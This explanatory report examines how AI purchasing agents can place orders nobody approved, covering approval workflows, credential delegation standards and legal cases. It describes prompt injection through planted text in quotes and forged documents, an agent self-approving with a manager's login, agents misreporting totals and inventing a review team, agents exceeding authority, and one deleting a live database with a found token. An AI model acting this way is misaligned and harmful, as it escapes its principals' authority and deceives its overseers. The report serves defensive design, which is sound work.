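# Preventing and detecting orders placed by AI agents without human approval

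## How a purchase order is approved, and what counts as an unapproved one

An AI agent is software, built on a language model, that chooses and carries out actions in other systems to reach a goal someone has set. Companies now use agents in purchasing, approval and logistics, where an agent can read a supplier's quote, fill in an order and submit it. To do this, the agent needs access to the company's purchasing system, and one simple way to provide it is to let the agent sign in as an employee. The system then records the agent's actions under the employee's name, so an order can appear in the records as a person's decision when no person made it.

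Companies can guard against unapproved orders by giving the agent its own sign-in details, limiting what it may spend, checking each action before it takes effect, tying each approval to one exact order, splitting conflicting steps between different people, and comparing the records afterwards. How much each safeguard helps depends on what goes wrong, and even a small purchase can go wrong in different ways. Suppose a maintenance planner who may approve orders of up to €5,000 asks an agent to reorder 40 bearings at €95 each from an approved supplier, for at most €4,000, delivered to Plant 2. If all goes well, the supplier receives one order for €3,800.

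### From requisition to payment

In Dynamics 365, Microsoft's business-management software, a purchase can begin with a requisition, an internal request to buy something. According to a Microsoft support answer, the company sets up a workflow whose conditions determine when a requisition needs routing, which user or role it goes to, and what that user can do with it. Software can compare the amount on the requisition with a limit and look the supplier up in a list, but it cannot tell whether Plant 2 needs bearings or whether the planner filled in the requisition herself.

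At the approval step, someone opens the request and approves it, rejects it, requests a change, or delegates it to another user. The workflow may also contain rules that approve some orders automatically, according to Microsoft's *Approve and confirm purchase orders*. When a person must respond, the software checks that the response came from an account authorized to give it. The check does not show that the account's owner gave the response or read the request first.

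A purchase order is the document sent to the supplier, listing the goods, quantity, price and delivery address. In Dynamics 365, an order can move through six statuses (Draft, In review, Rejected, Approved, Confirmed, Finalized), but only if the company has turned on a feature called change management. Without that feature, every order has the status Approved as soon as it is created, so the status doesn't by itself show that a manager approved the order. With the feature on, nobody can edit an approved order without first filing a change request, which returns the order to Draft. The company chooses which kinds of change need a new approval.

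The order then goes to the supplier, who reviews and accepts it before the buyer confirms it, as Microsoft's *Overview of the purchase order process* describes. On confirmation, the software stores an exact copy of the order and, if the company has enabled budget checks, checks it against the budget. A company can also schedule a job that confirms orders automatically once the supplier accepts them. Microsoft's *Purchase order statuses and versions* makes clear that the supplier cannot see the customer's internal approval workflow, so when it ships the bearings to the address on the order, it is trusting that somebody at the customer wanted them there.

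A warehouse worker records what arrives. When the invoice comes, accounts payable staff compare it with the purchase order and the record of receipt, a check called three-way matching. In the example in Microsoft's *Three-way matching policies*, the invoiced quantity must equal the quantity received, and the unit price may exceed the ordered price by no more than 8 per cent. Payment comes last, in a separate part of the software. These late checks all rely on the purchase order being right. If the order was wrong when it was sent, and the supplier delivers and invoices exactly what was ordered, the documents match and the company pays.

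### Who is acting, and with whose authority

Much therefore depends on the approval and on whether the system attributed it to the right party. In computer security, a principal is a person, organisation or program to which a system attributes actions and grants permissions. The planner is a principal in the purchasing system, but the agent becomes one only if the company registers it separately. A credential is what a system accepts as proof of who is acting, such as a password or a cryptographic key. Authentication means establishing who is acting, and authorisation means deciding whether that principal may take a particular action. The planner's password authenticates her equally well for a €3,800 order and a €50,000 order, so only authorisation stops the larger one.

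An agent can produce a valid signature while acting outside its delegated purpose, so successful authentication does not prove that it had the authority to act. This is the central concern of *Provable Authority* (2026), a ChainIT white paper by Blackburn, Hines and colleagues. ChainIT is promoting its own authority-checking system, so the proposed remedy calls for some caution, but the problem is real and can occur without an agent. As the paper also notes, a company can release a bank transfer to an account that changed after somebody approved the invoice.

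Delegation means passing part of one's authority to another principal, which stays visible as a separate party. The planner has authority to spend €5,000 but wants to delegate only enough to buy 40 bearings for one plant, for up to €4,000. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of research on the subject, describes such a grant as part of the user's authority, handed over under stated conditions and limited by the organisation's own policy. Two spending limits therefore apply at once. The company's €5,000 limit is stored in the purchasing system, but the planner's €4,000 limit is in her message to the agent, which the system can't access.

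The usual advice is least privilege, meaning no more permission than the task needs. An engineer can work out in advance what permissions ordinary software needs. This is harder with an agent because, as Zhou and Zhang point out, the user states a goal and the agent chooses the steps, and different routes to the same goal require different permissions. Reordering from a catalogue requires permission to place an order. Comparing fresh quotes may also require permission to read the planner's email. Anyone setting permissions before the agent has chosen its route may be tempted to grant both. The survey warns that the tools available to an agent show only what it can do, which may be much more than it is allowed to do.

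An agent that reads email or quotes is also exposed to prompt injection, in which someone places text in that material to make the agent follow instructions from a person with no authority over it. This can work because a language model takes in its user's instructions and the contents of outside documents as the same kind of text. An agent can properly learn from a quote that bearings cost €95, but the quote cannot authorise anything, however it is worded. Even so, the agent may act as though it did.

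The underlying fault is older than language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, which turned users' code into programs the machine could run, kept usage statistics in a system directory, so the staff had given it permission to write to files there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the file in that directory that held Tymshare's billing information. The user had no right to write to that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the billing information.

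In Hardy's view, the original code was correct until the staff added the extra permission. The compiler then had authority from both the user and the system's operators, and no way to keep the two separate. A confused deputy is a program that misuses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks that authority. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and carries permission to write to it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a name, and could not give one for a file he had no permission to write to. A purchasing agent with several people's passwords and a folder of suppliers' documents is in much the same position as the compiler.

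### Orders that no person sees

Many legitimate purchases are made without a person looking at the order, so an unapproved order can't be defined as one that no human looked at. The official comments to the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model statute for the US states from the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, give the example of a carmaker whose computer sends an order to a supplier's computer whenever incoming information falls within pre-programmed parameters. If the supplier's computer accepts on the same basis, no person handles the order on either side.

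Similarly, the master planning function in Dynamics 365 works out what the company will need and proposes planned orders. "Firming" a planned order turns it into a real one. Staff can do this by hand, but Microsoft's *Firm planned orders* also describes two automatic methods. One firms every planned order whose date falls within a set period. The other runs a stored query on a schedule and firms whatever matches. Planned orders have no approval workflow comparable to the one for requisitions, and a purchase order created by firming always has the status Approved, even if the company has turned on change management for everything else.

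An authorised person still chose the items, the periods and the query for these orders, and so gave a standing approval, which is permission in advance for any order that meets stated conditions. An unapproved order is one that no authorised person approved, either individually or through a standing approval whose terms it meets. Neither a person's glance at the screen nor the order's status field determines whether it was approved.

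The Center for Data Innovation's *Agentic Commerce Is Coming* (2026) observes that procurement requirements in regulated industries such as healthcare and financial services assume that a human authorised each transaction. It also finds it unclear whether an agent's operating parameters would satisfy the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which requires executives of public companies to personally certify their internal controls. Automatic reordering already strains the assumption of human authorisation, and agents add vagueness about the conditions for placing an order. An auditor can read a stored query to see exactly which orders it allows, whereas an agent may be working from a sentence or two of ordinary language.

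The planner's instruction is fairly precise but still needs interpreting. It gives no delivery date, so her approval would cover an order for delivery next week or the week after. It does not contain the word "once", but nobody would read it as permission to keep ordering. The €4,000 ceiling does not allow the agent to buy more than she asked for. An order for 42 bearings would cost €3,990 and pass any check on the total, but it would be unapproved because she asked for 40 and an order has to meet all of her terms.

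### Four ways the bearings order can go wrong

Suppose first that the agent orders 52 bearings for €4,940, perhaps because it has inferred from stock records that Plant 2 will soon need more. Because the total is below the planner's limit of €5,000, the purchasing system records an approved order in her name. She had the authority to approve the order and might have done so if asked. But nobody asked her, and the order exceeds her instruction by 12 bearings and her ceiling by €940.

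In the second case, the agent submits the correct order but receives no confirmation, perhaps because the connection dropped. It cannot tell whether the order went through, so it tries again. Zhou and Zhang list such retries, which can repeat an operation whose outcome is unknown, among the basic difficulties of controlling agents. The supplier now has two orders of €3,800 each, and the company is about to spend €7,600. Each order matches everything the planner specified, so a check that looks at one order at a time will pass both. But she approved only one order, so the second is unapproved.

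In the third failure, the quantity, price and supplier are correct, but the delivery address is wrong. The supplier's quote contains a line telling automated purchasing systems to use a new delivery address, and the agent puts that address in the order instead of Plant 2's. This is prompt injection. It makes the agent what Hardy called a confused deputy, because the agent used the planner's authority to follow an instruction from someone who had no say over where the company's goods go. Any control that checks only the order's total will miss the change, since the total is still €3,800.

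In the fourth case, the agent requests 80 bearings for €7,600. That is above the planner's limit, so the workflow correctly sends the request to a manager. But the agent also has the manager's login, perhaps left over from another task, and uses it to approve its own request. The record shows a requester and an approver with different names, as separation of duties requires (the rule that no single party may control two conflicting steps of one transaction), but one program did both. The sum is the same as for the duplicated order, but here the planner could not have made the purchase valid by agreeing to it, because the amount exceeds her limit.

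### Whether the company is bound

An order that nobody approved may still commit the company to the supplier. Under section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* reports that every US state except New York has adopted, two parties' programs can form a contract even if no individual knew of or reviewed what they did. Under section 9, an order from a company's own program counts as the company's act. The Act gives individuals a right to undo their own slips when they deal with another party's program, but a mistake by the buyer's own program generally falls under the ordinary law of mistake. It is less certain how the Act applies to language-model agents, because the comments by the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws assume software that stays within preset programming and leave the courts to adapt the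 definition if programs come to act autonomously. UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission on international trade law, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024, which has force only where a state enacts it. Unless the parties have agreed on another procedure, article 7 attributes an automated action to the person who uses the system for that purpose, and a surprising outcome is not enough to undo the attribution. The accompanying guide (UNCITRAL, 2025) distinguishes attribution from liability and does not change the law of agency, so national law determines whether the planner's or the manager's apparent consent binds their employer. The guide nonetheless starts from the principle that a party using an automated system bears the risk of its output. Under an optional article 8, the supplier may not rely on an action that the buyer could not reasonably have expected, if the supplier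 knew or should have known that the buyer did not expect it. The company would probably have to honour an order for 52 bearings, because it looks like any other order to a supplier who cannot see the planner's instruction. Two identical orders within a minute might alert a careful supplier to a mistake, and a supplier who planted the false address in its own quote could hardly claim to have been unaware.

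## How agents use a person's credentials and what the receiving system sees

A purchasing system identifies who is acting by the credential that arrives with a request. When the planner's agent submits the order for 40 bearings, the name in the record depends on the credential it used, which might be a browser session the planner has already opened, her password, an API key, an OAuth access token, or a service account that acts for many employees. The system cannot distinguish the agent from the planner with some of these credentials, while others show that software placed the order, but not always for whom.

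### What each credential puts in the record

When the planner logs in, the purchasing system gives her browser a session cookie, a string of characters that the browser sends with every later request to keep her logged in. An agent working inside the browser sends its requests with the same cookie. Comet, a browser from the AI company Perplexity, has an agent of this kind. Mondaq's *Web Scraping Digest* explains that the agent takes screenshots of the browser, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on how to navigate the site. The site receives requests from a logged-in user's browser, so a purchasing system would record that the planner created the order, just as if she had clicked the button herself. Requiring a code from her phone at login does not prevent this, because she enters the code before the agent starts.

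If a person gives an agent her password, it can log in while she is asleep, and the system records both the login and the order under her name. Some companies keep the password away from the language model. When Meta launched its AI assistant, Muse, it said that anything a user shares goes into secure storage, where the agent can use it without seeing it (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). Amazon has since complained that Muse appears to capture and store its customers' credentials and does not identify itself while browsing. Meta's arrangement may make a leak less likely, but a shop still can't tell from a correct password whether a person or an agent is logging in.

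Handing over personal and work credentials has quickly become a common way to give agents access, according to *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post by two identity specialists at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). An agent can also ask for a password halfway through a task. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting agents to outside tools and data, has a feature called elicitation that lets an agent request more input from its user. The protocol includes a warning against using elicitation for sensitive information, but a user who wants the bearings ordered may well type in whatever the agent requests.

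An API key is a string that one program sends with each call to another. The purchasing system looks up and records the account that the key belongs to. If the planner created the key, her name goes on the order. If an administrator created it for "warehouse integration", the record shows that a program placed the order but not which one, since any program with a copy of the key can use it. NIST says that such keys give broad access to a service and are often left unprotected in configuration files and logs.

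OAuth 2.0 is a standard that lets a program use a person's account without their password. A planner logs in at her company's login server and authorizes an agent to place orders. The server issues an access token, a short piece of data, usually signed and time-limited, that lets its holder call the purchasing system within the permissions she granted. The token usually names the planner and may also name the application that obtained it. If the purchasing system stores both names, an auditor can find every order that came through that application. But if the application contains both an order button and an agent, the stored names are the same whether the planner pressed the button or the agent placed the order itself.

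Many access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them. NIST's recommended remedies include DPoP, which also requires the holder to prove possession of a cryptographic key, so a stolen token is useless by itself. In September 2026, NIST (2026) issued final guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse. These measures keep strangers from using an agent's token, but they don't stop an agent that holds the token legitimately from placing orders without approval.

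A service account belongs to a program. In Dynamics 365, for example, an administrator can register an outside application and assign it a user account, whose permissions then apply to the application's calls. If only software uses that account, the company can see that software created the order. But if the agent works for 30 planners and managers, the purchasing system shows which of them wanted the bearings only if the application fills in a field such as "requester", and the system cannot verify the entry. The account also needs enough permission for the most senior of the 30, so the planner's €5,000 limit holds only if the application enforces it. The compiler at Tymshare, which combined users' and operators' authority, had the same weakness.

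The same product can put an agent in any of these positions. Microsoft's MCP server for Dynamics 365 lets an agent open forms, fill in fields and use most functions available to a person on screen. The agent is limited by the security roles of the account that connects it. If that is the planner's account, the agent can do whatever her roles allow, including approving orders of up to €5,000. If the company creates a separate account that can only draft orders, the agent can prepare the bearings order but not approve it.

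An agent installed on the planner's own computer under her user account is harder to confine. NIST warns that it can impersonate her and use her broad access. The company also has difficulty keeping a central list of such agents.

Some companies already let agents work under employees' names on tasks where it matters a great deal who acted. The OpenID Foundation (2026), a standards body for digital identity, told NIST that insurers' agents decide claims while logged in as human adjusters, and that private equity firms' AI assistants use partners' credentials to access SharePoint and email when examining possible mergers. In both cases the log shows the person's name, so after an unauthorised action an investigator cannot tell whether the person or the agent was responsible. These accounts come from the foundation's members and name no firms, so they show that the practice exists but not how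 common it is.

### Impersonation and delegation in two tokens

An agent that appears in the record only as the planner is impersonating her, even if she gave it permission. Under delegation, the record would name them both. OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange, which the Internet Engineering Task Force published in 2020 as RFC 8693, allows a login server to issue tokens for either arrangement. Decoded, a token that impersonates the planner might look like this:

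```
{
  "iss": "company-login",
  "aud": "purchasing",
  "sub": "planner",
  "scope": "orders.create",
  "exp": 1791363900
}
```

The issuer (`iss`) is the company's login server, and the audience (`aud`) is the system that should accept the token. The subject (`sub`) is the person whose authority the token carries, and no entry refers to an agent. The scope allows the holder to create orders, and `exp` gives the expiry time in seconds since the start of 1970, here 9.05 a.m. UTC on 7 October 2026. The login server signs the whole token, so nobody can alter an entry without invalidating the signature.

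A token for delegation has one more entry:

```
{
  "iss": "company-login",
  "aud": "purchasing",
  "sub": "planner",
  "act": { "sub": "reorder-agent" },
  "scope": "orders.create",
  "exp": 1791363900
}
```

The `act` entry, short for actor, names the party using the planner's authority. The purchasing system can now record "reorder-agent, on behalf of planner". It can also apply rules based on both identities, for instance that the planner may approve orders but the agent may only create them.

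To get this token, the agent needs a subject token, which represents the planner and comes from her own login, and an actor token, which represents the agent. The agent sends both to the login server in a token exchange request that names the purchasing system as the audience and order creation as the scope.

The login server checks that both tokens are genuine and still valid, then decides whether this agent may act for this planner. Her token may contain an entry, defined in the standard as `may_act`, that names a party entitled to act for her. If it doesn't, the server relies on the company's own rules. If both checks pass, the server issues the new token and the agent attaches it to the bearings order. The purchasing system verifies the token's signature, audience and expiry time before it reads the two names.

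Agents sometimes pass work to other agents. If the reorder agent asks a freight agent to arrange delivery, the freight agent can make its own token exchange. The new token will list the freight agent as the actor, with the reorder agent nested inside that entry. The standard lets a receiving system base access decisions only on the subject and the current actor. The entries for earlier actors help an auditor reconstruct the chain, but they don't stop an agent from passing work to one the planner doesn't know about.

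Token exchange can still leave the agent unnamed. The actor token is optional, and a login server may issue a token that names only the planner. A purchasing system can also accept the `act` entry but store only the subject, so the order still appears as hers alone. An exchange does not cancel the tokens used in it. If the purchasing system would accept the planner's original token, an agent that has kept it can use it and leave its own name out.

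A record with both names shows only that the login server accepted the agent as acting for the planner. The token above contains no quantity, price or address, so the agent could send it with an order for 52 bearings as easily as with one for 40. A company can also write narrower permissions into a token.

### Proving which agent it is

The exchange requires the agent to prove its own identity. The agent could use a password stored in a configuration file, but anyone who copied the file could then pose as the agent. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) suggest SPIFFE (the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) as one way to identify agents. SPIFFE gives cryptographic identities to workloads, which are running pieces of software. SPIRE is a program that implements the framework.

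An administrator first registers a name, such as "purchasing/reorder-agent", and the properties software must have to use it. These might include the machine it runs on, the system account it runs under and the program package it was started from. When the agent starts and requests an identity, SPIRE checks those properties with the operating system or the platform the agent runs on. If they match, SPIRE issues a short-lived certificate or signed token and replaces it before it expires. The agent therefore holds no permanent secret that could leak, and a login server set up to trust SPIRE can accept the signed token as the actor token in a token exchange.

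These checks cover where and how the program is running, but not what it has read since it started. An agent that takes a false delivery address from a supplier's quote keeps the same certificate, because it is still the same software on the same machine. Ten copies of the agent working for ten planners may share one name, in which case the certificate can't show which planner's task led to the order. The company needs the subject entry in the token, or a separate name for each copy, to find that out.

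A seller outside the company normally has no reason to trust the company's SPIRE server, but it can ask for signed web requests instead. HTTP Message Signatures, another Internet Engineering Task Force standard (RFC 9421, from 2024), lets the sender choose which parts of a request to sign, such as the site's name and the page's path. The agent's operator publishes a public key and keeps the matching private key. The agent signs with the private key, and the seller uses the public key to check that the signature is genuine and that nobody has changed the signed parts on the way. If the signature leaves out the body of the request, it doesn't protect the quantity and delivery address, which are usually there.

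Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, introduced in October 2025, uses these signatures for shopping agents. Visa approves agents and makes their public keys available to sellers. The signature on a request covers the seller's site and page, the period in which the request is valid, and a one-time value that prevents anyone from recording the request and resending it. A label shows whether the agent is browsing or paying. The agent can also send signed details about the customer and the payment.

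A bearings supplier using the protocol could tell an approved agent from an unknown bot, which it cannot do when an agent uses the planner's cookie. The supplier still would not know whether the planner asked for 40 bearings or whether her employer lets her spend €3,800. The protocol also does not identify agents that do not sign, so the supplier has to detect those by other means.

### Proposals for a common system

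South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose an extension to OAuth and OpenID Connect, a related login standard. It uses one token to identify the user, another to identify and describe the agent, and a delegation token in which the user authorises the agent to act within stated limits. A service that receives the delegation token can trace it to both the user and the agent. For the bearings order, this would give a supplier evidence that the planner had authorised this agent, which neither SPIFFE nor a signed request provides.

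The same paper suggests letting users describe permissions in ordinary language and having software turn them into precise rules that a person can inspect. The planner's message would suit this well because it already contains a quantity, a price, a supplier and a ceiling. But someone has to check the translation. If the software records the €4,000 ceiling but drops the quantity, the signed permission allows 42 bearings, and everyone who verifies it will find it valid.

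In October 2025 the OpenID Foundation published *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper with South as lead editor. It argues that existing standards work fairly well when one company controls both the agent and the systems it uses, but less well when an agent works across companies, keeps running after the user has left, or passes tasks to other agents. The paper recommends that developers replace impersonation with delegation that names both the user and the agent. It also says that agents that operate websites through a browser are particularly difficult to handle, because they can bypass the interfaces where OAuth would apply. Even if a company adopted token exchange everywhere, an agent could still use its purchasing screens while logged in as the planner.

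NIST wants to show how such standards work in practice. Its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds example systems from commercially available products, published a concept paper by Booth and colleagues in February 2026. Much of it consists of questions to industry about what information an agent's identity should contain, how to handle its keys, how an agent can prove its authority for a specific action, and how to trace that action to a person's authorisation. The paper lists office work, security analysis and software development as possible uses. It does not list purchasing, but the questions apply directly to it.

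The paper limited the first stage to agents inside organisations, where the organisation can control and observe both the agents and the systems they use, and excluded external agents from untrusted sources. The planner's employer would therefore get guidance on managing her agent, but a supplier deciding whether to trust that agent would not. NIST acknowledged in August that external agents are the harder problem, because a business has little or no control over the identity of a customer's agent and may struggle to tell it from a human.

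The center received around 650 emailed responses, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*. More respondents favoured adapting existing standards than replacing them. NIST has since published a summary of the comments and decided to consider consumer uses as well as those within companies. This widens the February scope but does not yet give sellers a way to deal with agents they have no reason to trust.

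The project's latest guidance is Booth (2026), in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, which NIST published on 27 October. It sets out ten principles. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises them: each agent should have an identity distinct from the people it works for and traceable to whoever launched it, with minimal, temporary and revocable access. The system should record what the agent does in a log that the agent cannot alter. NIST acknowledges that current technology does not fully meet every principle. The intended end product is a practice guide with example systems, but a notice for a conference session on 10 November, Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, still described the demonstration project as planned. The center's project page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*,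 invites comments on a rolling basis. (SI stands for "super intelligence", the term US federal agencies now use for AI.)

### Amazon v. Perplexity

A court case in California has tested whether a user's permission is enough for an agent to enter her account on another company's website. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 because Comet's agent was browsing and buying in customers' password-protected Amazon accounts, on the customers' instructions. Amazon objected that the agent did not identify itself and that Amazon's terms forbade it, and alleged that Perplexity had disguised the agent as an ordinary Chrome browser, as Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot* reports. Amazon sued mainly under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking law, which prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation.

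On 9 March 2026 the district court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary ban while the case continues. The court found that Amazon would probably win because Amazon had not authorised Perplexity's access, whether or not its customers had, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026).

The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted the ban on 4 August. On the evidence before it, the court found that the customer, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon. It did not rule that a customer's permission overrides Amazon's refusal. Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Vacates CFAA Injunction Against Perplexity's Comet AI Agent* explains that the court relied on how Comet works. The browser on the customer's computer communicates with Amazon, while Perplexity's servers receive screenshots and return instructions without contacting Amazon.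 Amazon argued that these instructions made the agent's actions Perplexity's own. Perplexity compared the agent to a browser feature that fills in an address.

The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could expose individual users to criminal liability. They limited their decision to the evidence in this case and expected the law to change as the technology does. The ruling does not settle how a court would treat an agent that logs in from its maker's own servers, because the facts would be different.

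Amazon then asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). On 10 September the appeals court rejected Amazon's latest bid to stop Perplexity (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Eleven days later Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted. Constantin notes that Amazon now relies on contract law rather than hacking law. Amazon had also just blocked Meta's Muse, telling customers that an unauthorised agent violates the conditions of use they have accepted.

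*Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026) reports that on 1 December the district judge dismissed some of the claims against Perplexity but let those about its assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed. The case continues, and no injunction from the March ruling is in force. For now, a customer's permission has defeated one hacking claim at a preliminary stage, and a seller can still forbid agents in its terms or block the ones it detects. If the planner's agent buys the bearings through her account on a supplier's website, the August ruling supports treating her as the person who entered the account. The ruling does not address whether she approved the order that the agent placed.

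## How agents come to place orders that nobody approved

An agent with access to a purchasing system may place an unapproved order because it misunderstood its user's instruction, followed text that an outsider had planted in a document, used a credential that nobody gave it, or believed a lie. The published cases of real purchases are small, such as a carton of eggs, a games console and several thousand napkins. None is a verified case of a company's agent placing a large order without approval, but such orders may have happened, since a company that discovered one would have little reason to announce it. The most serious published incidents occurred in software and security work and involved no purchases, but they exposed weaknesses that would matter just as much in a purchasing system.

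### Misreading or exceeding the instruction

In 2025 a journalist asked Operator, an early OpenAI agent that worked through its own web browser, to find the cheapest dozen eggs he could have delivered. According to his account in The Washington Post, *I let ChatGPT’s new ‘agent’ manage my life* (2025), he logged the agent in to grocery delivery services, which gave it access to the credit cards saved there. It first found eggs for $5.99 on a site with a $20 minimum order. He told it that it could add more eggs to check the final price, then walked away from his computer. The agent switched to another service, Instacart, and bought a dozen for $13.19. A tip and fees brought the total to $31.43. He learned of the purchase from an alert on his phone. The agent reported it afterwards but gave the total as $19.68.

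OpenAI told the newspaper that Operator should have asked for confirmation, as it was meant to before any significant or irreversible action, and that it was examining why the agent "occasionally doesn't send confirmations". That wording suggests that the safeguard relied on the model to detect that it was about to buy something and request confirmation. Instacart received an order from a logged-in customer with a saved card and had no reason to refuse it. The purchase lacked a confirmation step that the agent could not skip, such as one that the shop or card company required before taking payment.

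The same thing could happen to the planner if she asked her agent only to find the cheapest supplier of 40 bearings. If the agent then ordered them for €3,800, the order would be within her spending limit and the purchasing system would accept it, even though she had approved only a search.

Agents also misread figures. In another of the journalist's tests, Operator reported that his internet provider offered a plan for $13 a month. The plan was listed at $13 less than the $68 he was paying, but the agent had missed the minus sign. It gave the right total once he asked for the full price. A purchasing agent that confused the price of one bearing with the price of a pack could likewise place an order that it wrongly judged to meet the planner's terms. Comparing the order with a price list that the agent did not fill in would reveal the mistake.

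Mistakes are harder to define when the instruction is broad. Andon Labs, a startup that tests agents by giving them real businesses to run, opened a café in Stockholm in April 2026. An agent named Mona, built on Google's Gemini, manages almost everything except making and serving the coffee. Andon Labs told Mona to run the café profitably, be friendly and work out the operational details itself. According to The Star's *The barista is human* (2026), Mona ordered 6,000 napkins, 3,000 rubber gloves and four first-aid kits for the tiny café, as well as canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. It also ordered 120 eggs, although the café has no stove, according to the company's account quoted in Willison's *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (2026).

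It is unclear whether anyone approved the napkins. Andon Labs had given the agent something like a standing approval to supply the café, but the instructions the company has described include no quantities to check an order against. The planner's instruction is much easier to test because it specifies a quantity of 40.

A member of Andon Labs' staff blamed the café's ordering problems on the agent's context window, the limited amount of text that a language model can take in at once. When the record of an earlier order no longer fits, the agent has no memory of placing it. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that the agent placed ten separate orders with one supplier in 48 hours, and this memory loss may help explain why. The system lacked a check that used records kept outside the model to compare each new order with the stock on the shelves and the orders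 already on their way.

Correcting these mistakes took up other people's time. The agent often sent suppliers several emails with the subject "EMERGENCY" to cancel or change an order. Willison objects that the suppliers never agreed to take part in an experiment and argues that a person should be involved before an agent does anything that affects outsiders.

Even an agent that stays within its authority can buy badly. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs had an agent named Claudius, built on Claude Sonnet 3.7, run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. They told it that the inventory had room for about 30 of each product and that it should not make orders "excessively larger than this". After an employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, others wanted metal cubes too. Anthropic's *Project Vend* attributes the steepest fall in the shop's value to the agent's purchase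 of many of these cubes, which it then priced below cost. Choosing the stock was the agent's job, so a check on its authority would have found nothing wrong. The agent needed a check on whether its selling prices covered what it had paid.

The shop's second phase used newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and later 4.5, and a second agent that acted as Claudius's manager. An engineer asked whether the shop would contract to buy a large amount of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Anthropic's follow-up to *Project Vend* (2025) reports that both agents were ready to go ahead until another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts for onions. Claudius also began negotiating an hourly wage with an employee it wanted as a security guard, although it had no authority to hire anyone. Colleagues who saw these conversations stopped both plans.

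Spending limits in a purchasing system would not have helped, because the agents made these commitments in chat messages and never filled in an order form. The planner's agent could similarly email the supplier that the company would take 80 bearings. The €5,000 limit in the purchasing system would not stop that email, and the supplier might start preparing the goods.

An agent may also act on things it has made up. For a time, Claudius told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. It also described a conversation about restocking with a nonexistent person at Andon Labs. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) gives an example closer to purchasing controls. When asked who made sure that its prices were fair, an agent built on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b described a pricing and finance team that did not exist, invented names for its four members and claimed that at least two people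 reviewed every change.

An agent could falsely write in an order's notes that a manager had approved the order. Someone reading the notes later couldn't tell the invented approval from a real one. The purchasing system needs to get the approval from the manager's own account, which the agent must not be able to access.

### Instructions planted in documents

Prompt injection causes the false delivery address in the bearings example. The agent reads the planted line correctly but treats a supplier's words as if the planner had written them.

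Forged documents deceived the AI agents running a vending machine at the Wall Street Journal in late 2025. The newspaper installed the machine in mid-November, according to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1313*. The agent took staff requests over Slack, a workplace chat service. Slashdot's *Anthropic's AI Lost Hundreds of Dollars Running a Vending Machine* (2025) reports that it started with $1,000 and could make individual purchases of up to $80. After the first version went badly, Anthropic introduced one with a second agent as supervisor. Reporters then staged a boardroom coup with fabricated PDF documents, and both agents accepted them as legitimate. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI kiosk agent bought a PlayStation 5, ordered a live fish* also describes a fake board resolution that the agents did not question.

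The reporters had no authority over the business, and the documents worked only because the agents treated official-looking text as proof of authority. The agents could accept a change of management without anyone confirming it with a known person. Adding the supervisor didn't fix this, because it believed the same documents.

A purchasing agent reads quotes, order confirmations and delivery notices from outsiders. It may need to take a price or a delivery date from these documents, but not the address of Plant 2, which the company already knows. If the purchasing system compared the address on the order with a list that suppliers could not edit, it would reject the order with the false address even if the planted line had fooled the agent.

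The person or company that sends a document may not have written the planted text. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that an agent in one of its security tests had tried to plant instructions where it expected other automated systems to find and follow them. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says that the most serious attempts in these tests failed and that it found no evidence of resulting harm. The attempts still make it plausible that a quote from an honest supplier could contain instructions planted by somebody else's agent.

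How often planted text works depends heavily on the model. In Magentic Marketplace, a simulated market that Microsoft published in 2025, instructions hidden in sellers' messages led agents built on some models to send all their payments to a malicious seller, while agents built on other models resisted. Those models are now well out of date, so the results are a poor guide to how often an attack would succeed against an undefended agent that a company might install today.

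### Credentials the agent found

On 24 April 2026 an agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), it was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a separate area for testing changes. Nobody had asked it to delete anything. On the user's computer it found an access token for Railway, which hosted the database, and used the token to delete the storage volume that held the live data.

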